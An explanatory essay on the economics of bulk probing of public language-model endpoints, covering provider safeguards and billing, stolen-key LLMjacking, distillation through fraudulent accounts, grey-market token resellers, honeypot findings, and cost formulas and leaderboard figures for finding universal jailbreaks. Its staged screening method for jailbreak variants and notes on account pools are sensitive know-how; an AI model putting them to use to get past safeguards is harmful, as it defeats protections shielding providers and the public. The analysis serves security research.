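# The economics of mass probing of public language model endpoints

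## Who sends automated queries to chatbots in bulk, and why?

A probing campaign is a coordinated, automated series of queries meant to learn or extract something that the operator of an AI model does not want to give. The targets are chatbots such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, and the language models behind them. Anyone with an internet connection can reach these models at an endpoint, the network address where a model accepts queries. People mostly use a chat page, but a program can send queries through an API, an interface meant for software, day and night for as long as somebody pays. Whether a campaign is worthwhile depends on what each query costs, who pays for it and what the sender hopes to find.

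### The path of a query

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, documents most of the route a query takes. The query must first come from an account. On the API, the sender attaches a key, a secret string the company uses to identify whom to charge. The query is then subject to a rate limit, a cap on the number of queries or the amount of text an account may use in a given time. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists three standard customer tiers (Start, Build and Scale), each with a higher cap than the last.

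A classifier, a separate and usually smaller model, then judges whether to block the query. Classifiers run on every request to the Fable models, Anthropic's strongest on general sale, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. They check everything the model reads, including files and search results as well as the user's last message. If the query passes, it goes to the model, which may still decline in ordinary prose because it was trained to refuse such requests. Classifiers also check the answer while the model is writing it and can cut it off halfway. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, developers receive a different signal for a classifier's block than for the model's own refusal, so their programs can distinguish the two. Refusal training, classifiers and account bans are all safeguards, meaning measures that stop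 a model from giving prohibited help.

A weaker model may still answer a blocked query. Anthropic also keeps traffic to the Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Finally, billing for blocked queries matters to anyone who sends thousands of them. If a classifier stops an answer midway, the customer pays for the query and the text already written. If it blocks the query before any output, the charge depends on the subject, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The company charges for blocked queries about biology, building rival models and the model's hidden reasoning, but not for those about other subjects, including cybersecurity. It says it charges "to disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". It charges only where it measures few false positives (harmless requests that a safeguard wrongly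 blocks), presumably because honest customers would resent paying for the company's mistakes. Every blocked query counts against the sender's rate limit, even if there is no charge.

### Tokens, prices and who pays

Companies charge for the use of a model by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word, with separate prices for input and output. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for bulk work, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, while Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40. A 200-token question with a 300-token answer therefore costs about a sixtieth of a cent on the small model and 1.4 cents on the large one, eighty times as much. Token counts also vary between models, and Anthropic's newer ones split the same text into about 30 percent more tokens than its older ones.

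Google offers free input and output tokens on certain Gemini models and, in return, uses what people send to improve its products. On this free tier, rate limits rather than prices restrict how many queries people send. The tier includes Gemini 3.7 Flash, for which Google charges paying customers $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens until the end of 2026. The more advanced Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has no free tier.

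A provider is a company that runs a model and sells access to it. A deployer is a business that puts a provider's model behind its own public chatbot, such as a help window on a furniture shop's website, and pays the provider for each token. The shop pays whether the messages come from a shopper or from a program that sends forty thousand of them, and both use the chatbot for free.

Some organisations run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on their own server with a program such as Ollama. Others set up a proxy, a server that holds the company's API keys and forwards employees' queries to model providers. If the owner forgets to put a password on either kind of server, it unintentionally becomes a public endpoint.

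### What the senders want

Some senders want a jailbreak, a prompt or technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should prevent. A jailbreak that works on only one question is worth about as much as that answer, but a universal jailbreak works on most prohibited requests in a domain, so its finder can use or sell it repeatedly after a single search. Its value depends on how much more capable the guarded model is than unguarded ones. Nobody needs to jailbreak Fable for an explanation that a free open-weight model will give to anyone. Anthropic puts heavy safeguards on cybersecurity and biology because it thinks Fable's abilities there could do catastrophic damage, and by the same reasoning a universal jailbreak in those domains would be worth the most to someone who wants to cause harm.

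Others want the answers themselves, to use as training data for their own models. This practice, called distillation, is now the main form of model extraction, the attempt to learn a model's parameters, training data or abilities from its answers alone. Each good answer adds a little value as a training example, and the whole collection is worth whatever the copier would otherwise have spent on examples of the same quality. The reasoning behind an answer can be worth more to a copier than the answer, which is presumably why Anthropic blocks requests for it outright rather than passing them to a weaker model.

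Other bulk queries come from thieves, who find an open server or get hold of somebody's key and use the model at the owner's expense. Security specialists call this LLMjacking, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the fraudulent bills in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026), which draws on the same research, gives extremes of more than $100,000 in a single day and as much as $1 million before the victim cut off access. These losses are a poor guide to what the thieves earned. One resale service, Jet Night, which Google believes runs on stolen keys, offers unlimited use for about $60 a month. At the official price, $60 buys 1.5 million output tokens of Fable 5.2. A heavy user could go through many times that in a month, so the reseller may take in a few cents for each dollar on the victim's bill. Thieves also use the stolen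 computing themselves. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) described an AI agent that took over exposed models and used them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

In a cost-exhaustion attack, also called denial of wallet, the sender runs up the operator's bill to make the chatbot too expensive to keep open. The sender has no use for the answers. The value of a successful attack depends on how much the sender wants the chatbot shut down, and it has no market price.

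Some bulk querying is legitimate. Providers attack their own models to find weaknesses, researchers do it to publish the results, and others do it for bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who find and report flaws. A successful attack earns the tester a reward or a paper, but it may be worth much more to the provider, who can prevent the harm the flaw would have caused if someone malicious had found it. To the provider, a bounty hunter's thousand queries can look a lot like a criminal's.

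### What decoy servers have recorded

Much of the public data on bulk probing comes from honeypots, decoy servers that imitate carelessly run ones and record who connects to them. GreyNoise, a security company that monitors scanning across the internet, ran honeypots posing as Ollama servers and recorded 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, among which two campaigns stood out.

In one campaign, the senders tried to make the decoys connect to outside machines, a standard test for a known type of flaw. The traffic came from 62 addresses in 27 countries and peaked over Christmas, with 1,688 sessions in 48 hours. Nearly all of it had the same technical fingerprint, so the senders probably used the same tool. GreyNoise thought they were security researchers or bounty hunters, though rather aggressive ones.

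The other campaign began on 28 December. In eleven days, two addresses produced 80,469 sessions, 88 percent of everything the decoys recorded. The campaign tested more than 73 model endpoints, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and xAI. The senders used trivial queries, writing "hi" 32,716 times and asking 27,778 times how many states there are in the United States. Such queries set off no alarm, and the replies show whether a model is working and perhaps which model it is. GreyNoise thinks the senders were professionals compiling a list of targets, and that they were looking for misconfigured proxies that would give them free use of commercial models.

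The senders in this campaign were checking whether strangers' servers gave access to models such as GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. They did not attack the chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and GreyNoise's decoys could not have recorded such an attack. The figures are therefore good evidence that somebody was mapping exposed servers and proxies on a large scale, but they are not evidence of jailbreaking or copying. Theft is a reasonable inference, because both addresses had a history of attacks on other software, covering more than 200 known flaws. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* suggests that the noisiness of the scans points to an opportunist out for money.

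Other decoys have recorded similar activity. Between February and June 2026, Zenity Labs, another security firm, counted about 60,000 requests from 235 addresses that did little more than check whether a server was alive. It noted that harmless researchers use the same techniques, but nine of the ten busiest addresses already had a bad reputation with other security services. A case from the same winter as GreyNoise's shows what can follow the mapping. Techzine reported on 35,000 sessions that Pillar Security traced to a supply chain whose participants found exposed endpoints, checked that they worked and made money from the access.

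*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) gives the newest and most detailed breakdown. Its 14 decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks from late October. Of these requests, 76.5 percent were inventory checks (lists of models, version numbers and health checks). Another 5.8 percent were attempts to use a model without permission, and only 1.8 percent, from 32 addresses, were jailbreaks or attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. These figures do not show that jailbreak hunting is rare in general, because an open server running an ordinary open-weight model has few safeguards to defeat. Someone who wants a jailbreak for Claude has to look for it on Claude, where only the provider has the logs.

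### When a campaign pays

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) offers a simple model of criminal profit that helps explain why someone would send a server the same question 27,778 times. The value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack. The model was designed for ordinary software, where most of the cost comes before the first victim. An application with 10,000 users costs less to attack than one with 10 million, but nowhere near a thousand times less, so criminals target the larger one.

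Probing a model needs one more term, because every attempt has its own price and most attempts may fail. A campaign pays if

**value of a success × number of successes > fixed cost + cost per query × number of queries**

The fixed cost is what the sender spends once, regardless of the number of queries. It includes writing the software, arranging access, and the hours spent on both. Carlini and colleagues treat time and money as interchangeable, which is crude but adequate here. The cost per query, or marginal cost, is what one more query adds to the total.

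In a hypothetical campaign, a sender spends $500 on preparation and one cent per query. One query in a thousand succeeds, and each success is worth $20. After 10,000 queries, the sender has spent $600 and earned $200. But each query earns two cents on average and costs one, so it recovers one cent of the $500, and the campaign breaks even after 50,000 queries. After 200,000, the sender has spent $2,500 and earned $4,000.

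A defender can raise the sender's fixed cost or the cost of each query. If preparation costs $1,000 instead of $500, the break-even point rises to 100,000 queries, and a sender who exceeds that volume still profits. If instead each query costs two cents, it costs as much as it brings in, so the sender can't recover the $500 at any volume. Halving the success rate has the same effect. A higher fixed cost therefore deters only small campaigns, while a high enough marginal cost also deters large ones.

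The senders described above differ widely in what they pay per query, how often they succeed and how much each success is worth. Someone who scans for open servers pays almost nothing per query, because the server's owner supplies the computing, and can tolerate a tiny success rate; a handful of working proxies might justify all 80,469 sessions. A copier gets something useful from most queries but earns little on each, so the price of a token matters a great deal. For a jailbreak hunter, each later use of a jailbreak counts as a success, so one universal jailbreak can cover the cost of thousands of failed attempts.

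Carlini and colleagues model only attackers who want money, though they list others who don't: curious people, ideologues and states. The condition still holds for these attackers, but the value of a success is whatever it is worth to them. Someone who wants to ruin a competitor or build a weapon may value a success at far more than any buyer would pay, so a price per query that stops a reseller may not stop them.

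## What does a million queries cost the attacker?

Someone who plans a large campaign has to buy several things from different sellers, and the "cost per query" in the break-even condition hides most of them. Written out, the bill is

**total = fixed cost + N × (query + generation + judging) + accounts used × price per account**

where N is the number of queries. The query term is the provider's charge for reading one question and writing one answer. Generation pays for the sender's own model, which writes the questions, since nobody types a million of them by hand. Judging pays for a model that reads each answer and scores it, for example as a refusal or as usable training data. Accounts have a separate term because rate limits and bans push a large sender to spread the queries over many of them. Labour belongs to the fixed cost.

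Some campaigns skip items. Whoever kept sending "hi" to GreyNoise's decoys needed no model to write it.

### A worked example

In this example, a sender puts a million questions of 200 tokens to either Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2 at list price and gets answers of 300 tokens. For each question, the sender's own model reads 500 tokens of instructions before writing it, and the judge reads 800 tokens and replies with 10. Both helpers cost the same per token as Haiku. A sender who attacks Claude would more likely use a small open-weight model for these tasks, probably at a similar cost.

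Two campaigns reported by Anthropic suggest how many accounts an attacker needs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or some 670 per account. Anthropic later accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges through roughly 25,000 accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Running 29 Million Fake Queries to Clone Claude*. That is about 1,150 per account over a month and a half, or 26 a day, no more than a heavy user might send. At these rates, a million queries take between 870 and 1,500 accounts, and the example uses 1,000.

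The price of an account is harder to establish, but the resale trade gives a rough ceiling. Some resellers collect the $5 of free credit that comes with a new Anthropic API account (Qian, 2026, *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*). That credit usually resells for 50 to 70 cents, so a reseller who paid more than that for the account would lose money. The example assumes $1 per account, which is probably a little high for a bulk buyer.

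The labour figure, 40 hours at $50 an hour, is also an assumption. So is the price of $5 a gigabyte for traffic through rented internet addresses, which keep the accounts from all connecting from the same place. Ten gigabytes should be ample for a million short exchanges, so this adds only $50.

| Item | Haiku 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries, at list price | $170 | $13,600 |
| Generation | $150 | $150 |
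| Judging | $85 | $85 |
| 1,000 accounts at $1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Rented addresses | $50 | $50 |
| Labour | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| **Total** | **$3,455** | **$16,885** |

The provider's charge for tokens makes up 81 percent of the bill on Fable but 5 percent on Haiku, where labour is the largest item. If Anthropic doubled Haiku's price, the sender would pay only $170 more. In a campaign ten times as large, labour would cost the same but accounts would cost ten times as much, so accounts would become the largest item on Haiku, at $10,000 out of about $16,500.

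The Fable figure depends mostly on the length of the answers, which account for $12,000 of the $13,600. Someone hunting for jailbreaks mostly gets refusals. If these averaged 50 tokens, the total would fall to $3,600, or less if Anthropic blocked some queries without charging for them. Answers of 3,000 tokens, which someone copying the model might prefer, would raise the total to $121,600.

The cost also depends on the choice of helper models. If Fable wrote the questions and judged the answers, those two items would cost $18,800 instead of $235. Most senders can avoid this expense because telling a refusal from an answer doesn't require a frontier model. Judging whether a long technical answer is correct is harder and may require one.

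The price of accounts could also change the total cost. Qian cites a black market in iris scans for the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin, where scans of people in Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30. If every account required a real person at about that price, 1,000 accounts would cost $30,000, more than everything else on the list, even on Fable. Identity checks are an attempt to raise the price of accounts in this way.

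### The market for access

Many senders can avoid the list price by using a reseller, an intermediary that sells access to a provider's model, often without permission and below the official price. Resellers are also called relays or shadow APIs, and Chinese developers call them transfer stations. The customer sends queries to the reseller's server, which forwards them through an account pool, a large set of accounts that one operator runs together so that each stays under its limits. The provider sees the reseller's accounts but not the customer.

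The trade exists mainly because Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in China. Qian's buyers are students, professors, programmers and hobbyists, most of whom want help with code. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that 187 academic papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed, relied on 17 such services for their results. An attacker can therefore rent part of a pool that somebody else built for programmers instead of setting one up.

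Sellers quote their prices as a fraction of the provider's. In May 2026 Qian put the usual rate for a dollar's worth of Claude tokens at 1 yuan, about 14 cents, though some sellers charged as little as 5 cents. In *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a Chinese user similarly describes dozens of services on the shopping site Taobao charging a fifth to a tenth of the official price. *free tokens for sale*, from the login and identity software company Okta, describes an English-language seller who charged 5 to 15 percent, depending on the model. In *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market*, Dekker (2026) reports finding Claude on Telegram in November at six cents on the dollar. That offer relied on free accounts for Kiro, Amazon's programming tool, which runs on Claude.

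The lowest prices come from Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, who tracked 49 relays. The ten cheapest sold at median discounts of 94.1 to 97.8 percent, which means 2 to 6 cents on the dollar. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. (Lenhard converts this to 13 cents on the dollar, but 0.13 is the price in yuan, and in dollars it is under 2 cents.)

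These are asking prices, and some sellers deliver nothing. Okta contacted a seller who wanted $40 for a trial account with an AI video service, supposedly safer than a hacked account because no rightful owner would complain. The offer was a scam, and a well-known criminal forum had already banned the seller. Some resellers also don't undercut the provider. Half of the 20 relays that Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied in *What the Middleman Delivers* charged the official price or more, presumably to people who have no other way to pay or connect.

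Estimates of the market's size are poor. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that, according to one tenant of a Beijing office building, six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to American models. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) repeats a report of tens of thousands of such businesses nationwide, without saying who counted them. The English-language side looks much smaller. Two services that accidentally exposed their user counts to Okta had fewer than 1,000 customers each. Dekker's Telegram channels give some idea of the growth, with mentions of Kiro accounts rising from a few hundred a month in spring 2026 to tens of thousands by midsummer.

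Few participants run the whole supply chain. Lenhard describes merchants who supply accounts and payment cards, operators who combine the accounts into pools, and relays that sell the pooled access to the public. Many businesses do more than one of these jobs. Relays compete on comparison sites and pay commissions for new customers. If a provider shuts down one relay, the pool operators behind it can sell through another.

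### Who pays the rest of the bill

A reseller who charges six cents for Claude tokens that list for a dollar must get them for less than six cents, so somebody else pays most of the cost. The discount overstates the provider's loss, because the tokens cost less than a dollar to produce and many buyers would never have paid full price. Even so, six cents is unlikely to cover the cost of the computing.

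Free credits shift the cost to cloud companies and AI providers. In July 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered new customers $100 and another $100 for completing certain tasks. The seller that charged 5 to 15 percent of the list price told customers that it ran on these credits. It therefore took in $5 to $15 for each $100 of service that Amazon gave away. Startups can get up to $100,000 in credits from Anthropic and $350,000 from Google. Okta found a second seller that attributed its low prices to startup credits. A seller charging a tenth of the list price would take in $10,000 from a $100,000 grant.

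Anthropic loses money on the flat fee when customers share a subscription. Its Max plan costs $200 a month, and tokens used under the plan cost far less than the same tokens on the API. Presumably the price makes sense because most subscribers leave much of their allowance unused. A reseller splits one plan among several customers, who together use as much of it as they can. Resellers also buy other people's unused quota and use company and university discounts.

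Payment fraud brings the reseller's cost close to zero. If the reseller pays with a stolen card, the cardholder bears the charge, or the provider does once the cardholder disputes it. Some operators pay with their own cards and reclaim the money after the provider has already run the queries. If the reseller uses a stolen API key, the key's owner pays the list price and so loses more on more expensive models.

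According to Lenhard, resellers also send traffic through the poorly protected support chatbots of ordinary businesses, which then pay for the usage. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was already reluctant to put AI applications online because he feared large bills, and he became more reluctant when he learned that a whole market can profit from each unprotected endpoint.

Finally, resellers may profit from their customers' data. Every question and answer passes through the reseller's server, and records of programmers working with Claude make good training material. Several Chinese developers say that resellers use cheap access to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs. Qian could not verify that resellers sell the logs systematically, though sellers in Dekker's channels promised buyers bulk usage data. If they do, log sales may subsidise some of the low prices without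 any theft. Relays would also be risky for anyone searching for jailbreaks, because the operator gets a copy of every prompt that works.

Nobody has measured how much of the supply comes from each source. Qian found the share from stolen cards difficult to verify. Without these figures, we can't tell how the losses are divided among Anthropic, Amazon, banks and deployers.

Because of the discount, a higher list price would cost these buyers little. If Anthropic doubled the price of Fable, the million queries in the example would cost an honest customer another $13,600, but someone who pays six percent of list would pay only $816 more.

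### Whether buyers get the model they pay for

A reseller can also save money by supplying a cheaper model than the one it advertises, which *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls model substitution. The substitute may be a smaller model from the same family, a compressed version of the advertised model, or another company's model. The buyer sees only the output text and a model label, both of which the seller controls.

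Zhang and colleagues tested three of their 17 services in depth. They sent each endpoint a set of questions and compared its answers with those of known models, a method called fingerprinting. When they tried the method on servers whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged 3 percent of the honest cases and missed 5 percent of the substitutions. On the three services, 11 of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one they were sold as. Two sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But four of the 11 matched a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, so a failed test doesn't always mean the seller was cutting costs.

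In the same study's best-known result, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 percent of medical exam questions correctly through the official API and about 37 percent through the three services. Qian takes this as evidence of swapped models. However, the fingerprints at all three services matched the genuine Gemini 2.5 Flash, though less closely at one. Zhang and colleagues say that performance alone can't establish what was wrong with the answers.

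Wu and colleagues supply more recent evidence from relays that sell GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They sent each relay factual questions that the real model gets right and cheaper models tend to miss, then compared the answers with official ones collected at the same time. Seven of the ten cheap relays differed from the official model, compared with two of the ten that charged full price or more. With so few relays, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, the result changed for seven of 35 combinations of relay and model. The sample leaves out relays without an English interface and those that take only cryptocurrency, so it provides little evidence about the cheapest sellers on Taobao and Telegram.

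Substitution raises the attacker's real price of access. If only half the answers come from the right model, six cents on the dollar becomes twelve, which is still cheap. Whether the other half does any harm depends on the campaign. A copier who trains on answers from a weaker model gets a worse product and may not notice. A jailbreak hunter may be misled about what works. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of one known jailbreak on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the answers scored 0.90 for harmfulness through the official API and about 0.67 through the resellers. For some other combinations of model and jailbreak, a reseller's score was higher than the official one. The hunter can cheaply retest apparent successes on the official endpoint, but finding the prompts that failed on the relay and would have worked on the real model would be expensive.

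For short queries, padded bills could matter more than substitution. Five of the relays that Wu and colleagues tested reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. The relays might be adding instructions to each query, or they might be inventing the extra tokens. The researchers could check account balances at six services, and all six charged for exactly the tokens they reported, including one that reported extra.

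If a relay offered Fable at 6% of Anthropic's price, a million short queries would cost $816 instead of $13,600. The reseller would supply the accounts and addresses, so the whole campaign would cost about $3,050, two thirds of it for labour. If the relay added 4,200 input tokens to each query, the cost of the queries would rise from $816 to about $2,800. With 60,000 extra tokens per query, it would be about $29,600, more than twice what Anthropic would charge for the queries without the extra tokens.

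## How much does it cost to find a working jailbreak?

Jailbreak hunters pay for their failures as well as their successes, so the price of a jailbreak depends mostly on how many attempts fail first. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the attempts before it, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. The expected cost is therefore

**c / p**

All of the first N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success within N attempts is

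**1 − (1 − p)^N**

Suppose each attempt costs one cent and one in a thousand works. The expected cost of finding a working jailbreak is $10, but a $10 budget gives only a 63 percent chance of finding one. A 95 percent chance requires about $30, enough for 3,000 attempts.

A hunter who finds no working jailbreak can use the same arithmetic to put an upper limit on the success rate. If three attempts in a thousand worked, a run of 1,000 failures would occur only about 5 percent of the time. After 1,000 failures, the hunter can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 0.3 percent, though it could be zero. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit after N failures is roughly 3/N.

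### When attempts are alike and requests are not

Both formulas treat attempts as independent, which they often aren't. Sending the same prompt a thousand times to a model that always gives the same reply amounts to a single attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) warns that success rates for N attempts mean little unless the attempts really differ, and suggests dividing the number of distinct responses by N to check. A result near 1 suggests that they do differ. Dependence can also help the hunter, who may learn from each failure and choose a better next attempt.

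Requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose that one attempt in 10 works for half the requests on a list, and one in 1,000 works for the other half. The average success rate is about 5 percent, for which the formula predicts success on 99 percent of requests within 100 attempts. The actual figure would be 55 percent, because nearly all the easy requests would succeed but fewer than a tenth of the hard ones would. The average number of attempts needed per request would be 505, while the formula gives 20.

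*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) studied attacks in which the attacker sends many random variations of a refused request and keeps the first success. It reported that success followed a power law. Roughly, the share of requests with no success after N attempts falls in proportion to N^−ν, where the exponent ν is fixed. If ν is 1, doubling the attempts halves that share, and if ν is 0.5, halving it takes four times as many attempts. If the exponent did stay fixed, testers could pay for a hundred attempts per request and calculate the success rate for ten thousand.

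Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, found no fixed exponent for how the number of unbroken requests falls as attempts increase. The experiments used five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and a standard list of harmful requests, 400 of them for the main models. On two models, Biroli made 10,000 attempts per request. The exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between a hundred and a thousand. With an exponent of 0.1, halving the number of unbroken requests takes about a thousand times as many attempts, but with an exponent of 2 it takes 1.4 times as many. A tester who fits a fixed power law to the first hundred attempts will therefore overestimate an attacker's cost to break the remaining requests. In Biroli's tests, the share of unbroken requests predicted by such a fit was off by a factor of up to 20.

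Biroli attributes this to enormous variation in success rates between requests. The easy requests succeed early, so at large N the result depends on the hardest ones. On a finite list, a single request eventually dominates, and from then on the curve follows the simple formula with that request's success rate, p. Other researchers had reported a switch to faster, exponential growth at large N, which Biroli thinks results only from short lists.

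The choice of judge had an even larger effect. For one of the models, the hardest request on the list took about 100 attempts when a lenient judge model scored the answers. With a stricter judge, the estimate from Biroli's curve is about 20,000. When people checked a sample of the answers blind, they considered only 14 percent of the lenient judge's "jailbreaks" harmful, against 79 percent of the stricter judge's. Someone who relies on a poor judge will therefore underestimate the cost of a working jailbreak, because most of the ones they find will be useless.

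These were small models with no classifiers in front of them and nobody to ban the sender, so the absolute numbers are a poor guide to the price of breaking Claude or ChatGPT. Biroli's model also leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. An older paper, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, looked for a pattern in the variations that worked and found no significant one. If there is none, an attacker who gets lucky on one request may learn little that helps with the next, and without a universal jailbreak has to pay for a new search.

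### Measuring robustness by cost

Most published tests report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack works within a set number of attempts. This rate doesn't show how much a successful attack costs. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Under Pressure* that a model that complies at once and one that complies only on the tenth attempt both score 100 percent in a test with ten attempts. They prefer the older practice in computer security of rating a system by the work needed to break it.

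The unit of computing is the floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step. The count includes operations by the attacked model, any model that helps write the prompts, and the judge. A risk-compute curve plots the share of requests broken against the average computing used per request, as the number of queries rises. Compute to 50% risk is the average computing per request at which an attack first breaks half the requests. If the attack never breaks half within its budget, the figure is infinite.

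The researchers drew these curves for ten open models of at most 8 billion parameters, using three kinds of attack and up to ten queries per request. They used two standard lists of 200 and 100 harmful requests, and repeated everything with ten random seeds.

Model size affected the compute needed for one attack much more than for another. Between the 0.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose 20-fold, from 20 to 400 trillion operations, under a computation-heavy attack that requires access to the model's parameters. Under a low-compute attack that uses stock prompts, it rose only 2.8-fold, from 8.2 to 22.8 trillion. With ten queries, the stock-prompt attack succeeded on 99% of requests to the small model and 94% of requests to the large one.

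Most of the 20-fold increase probably comes from the expense of running a bigger model rather than from better refusals. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so it needs about 15 times as much computing for each token. Someone attacking a closed model through an API would not pay for that computing directly.

Training had a less predictable effect. The developers of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, published a version from each stage of its training. With the low-compute attack, reaching 50% risk took 9 trillion operations on the raw model, 52 trillion after the first stage of instruction training, 41 trillion after the next stage and 26 trillion after the last. The finished model therefore took half as much compute to break as the version from the first stage. On another model, which had extra safety training, the compute needed varied about fivefold between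 categories of harm, and cybercrime was among the categories that needed the least, so a single figure per model can mislead.

Each query adds to the sender's computing costs and gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, proposed a cost-aware success rate that gives less credit for successes that took more calls to the target. A success on the first call counts as 1, and one that uses the whole budget counts as 0.8. On three small open models, this lowered one attack's score by 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points and another's by 3.4 to 12.

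The range is wider because that attack always ran through its full 20 rounds, so in all three cases the score dropped by exactly 20 percent, the most the formula allows. The researchers also chose the 20 percent figure rather than estimating the risk of detection. Adding the risk to c in dollars might be more useful. If one attempt in a hundred costs the sender a $1 account, each attempt costs an average of one cent more, which is almost three times what Anthropic charges for a short refused query on Fable 5.2.

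### FAR.AI's test of four leading models

FAR.AI, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI safeguards, has put prices on jailbreaking commercial models. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) tested xAI's Grok 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. The tests used 1,500 variants, which are ready-made attacks that software can fill with any request. Software assembled 1,000 of them at random from mostly public components, and one experienced tester put together the other 500. None adapted to the target's replies.

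The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. With 72 requests in each, trying every variant on every request and model would have taken 2.16 million queries. The researchers therefore screened the variants in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. They tried each variant on eight requests and kept it if it succeeded on at least four.
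2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests and again kept those that succeeded on at least half.
3. They ran the remaining variants on all 72 requests. A variant that succeeded on at least 75 percent counted as a universal jailbreak.

The first stage took 240,000 queries, about a ninth of the full number.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert-chosen variants | Average cost of one, random search | Cost of the first one, by FAR.AI's formula |
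| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206; biology over $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581; biology over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in every domain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in every domain |

The average costs are FAR.AI's spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, which is c/p again. They imply that testing a random variant cost about $3.70 for Grok, where 6.3 percent of variants worked, and about $5 for Gemini, where 1.8 percent worked.

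Expertise lowered the price by raising p. Of the expert-chosen variants, 77 percent worked on Grok in at least one domain and 46 percent on Gemini. If each cost as much to test as a random variant, a jailbreak would cost about $5 on Grok and $11 on Gemini. The true figures would be higher, because more variants would reach the long final stage and the expert would have to be paid.

Expert time can be the larger expense on a well-defended model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The testers broke every system they tried, but the time needed for a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models released six months apart. At $50 an hour, that time would cost about $8 for the earlier model and $350 for the later one.

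### How FAR.AI calculates the dollar figure

An attacker may need only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 found on Grok could be versions of the same idea. In Appendix B of their report, Timm and colleagues therefore estimate what a budget-conscious attacker would pay for a first universal jailbreak. This attacker tries each variant on eight requests and drops it if it succeeds on fewer than half. Variants that pass go through a longer test, for a total of 103 requests. That is the number needed to tell a true success rate of 85 percent from one of 75 percent with reasonable confidence. In simplified notation, the formula is

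**cost = a × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (1 / w) × r**

where a is the price of one attempt, s is the share of variants that pass the short test, w is the share that pass both tests, and r is a correction for near-duplicates. The part in square brackets is the average number of attempts spent on each variant, and 1/w is the number of variants the attacker goes through.

In a hypothetical example, an attempt costs 2 cents, s is 10 percent, w is 5 percent and r is 3. The average variant takes 17.5 attempts and costs 35 cents. Testing 20 variants costs $7, which the correction raises to $21. Without the short test, every variant would need 103 attempts and the total would be about $124. FAR.AI's estimates show a similar saving. On Grok, leaving out the short test raises the range from $102–206 to $719–954, again excluding biology.

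The correction for near-duplicates is debatable. If k of the M variants in a pool work and an attacker tries them in random order, the first success comes on average at attempt (M + 1)/(k + 1), whether or not the working variants resemble each other. *Depth, Not Breadth* gives the same formula. For Grok, that is the 16th variant, and for Gemini the 53rd. Duplicates do matter if the attacker has different tools, which might lack the one idea that works, or if the provider has already blocked that idea. The plain average is probably the better guide to the cost of repeating FAR.AI's own search, and the corrected figure may be more realistic for other attackers.

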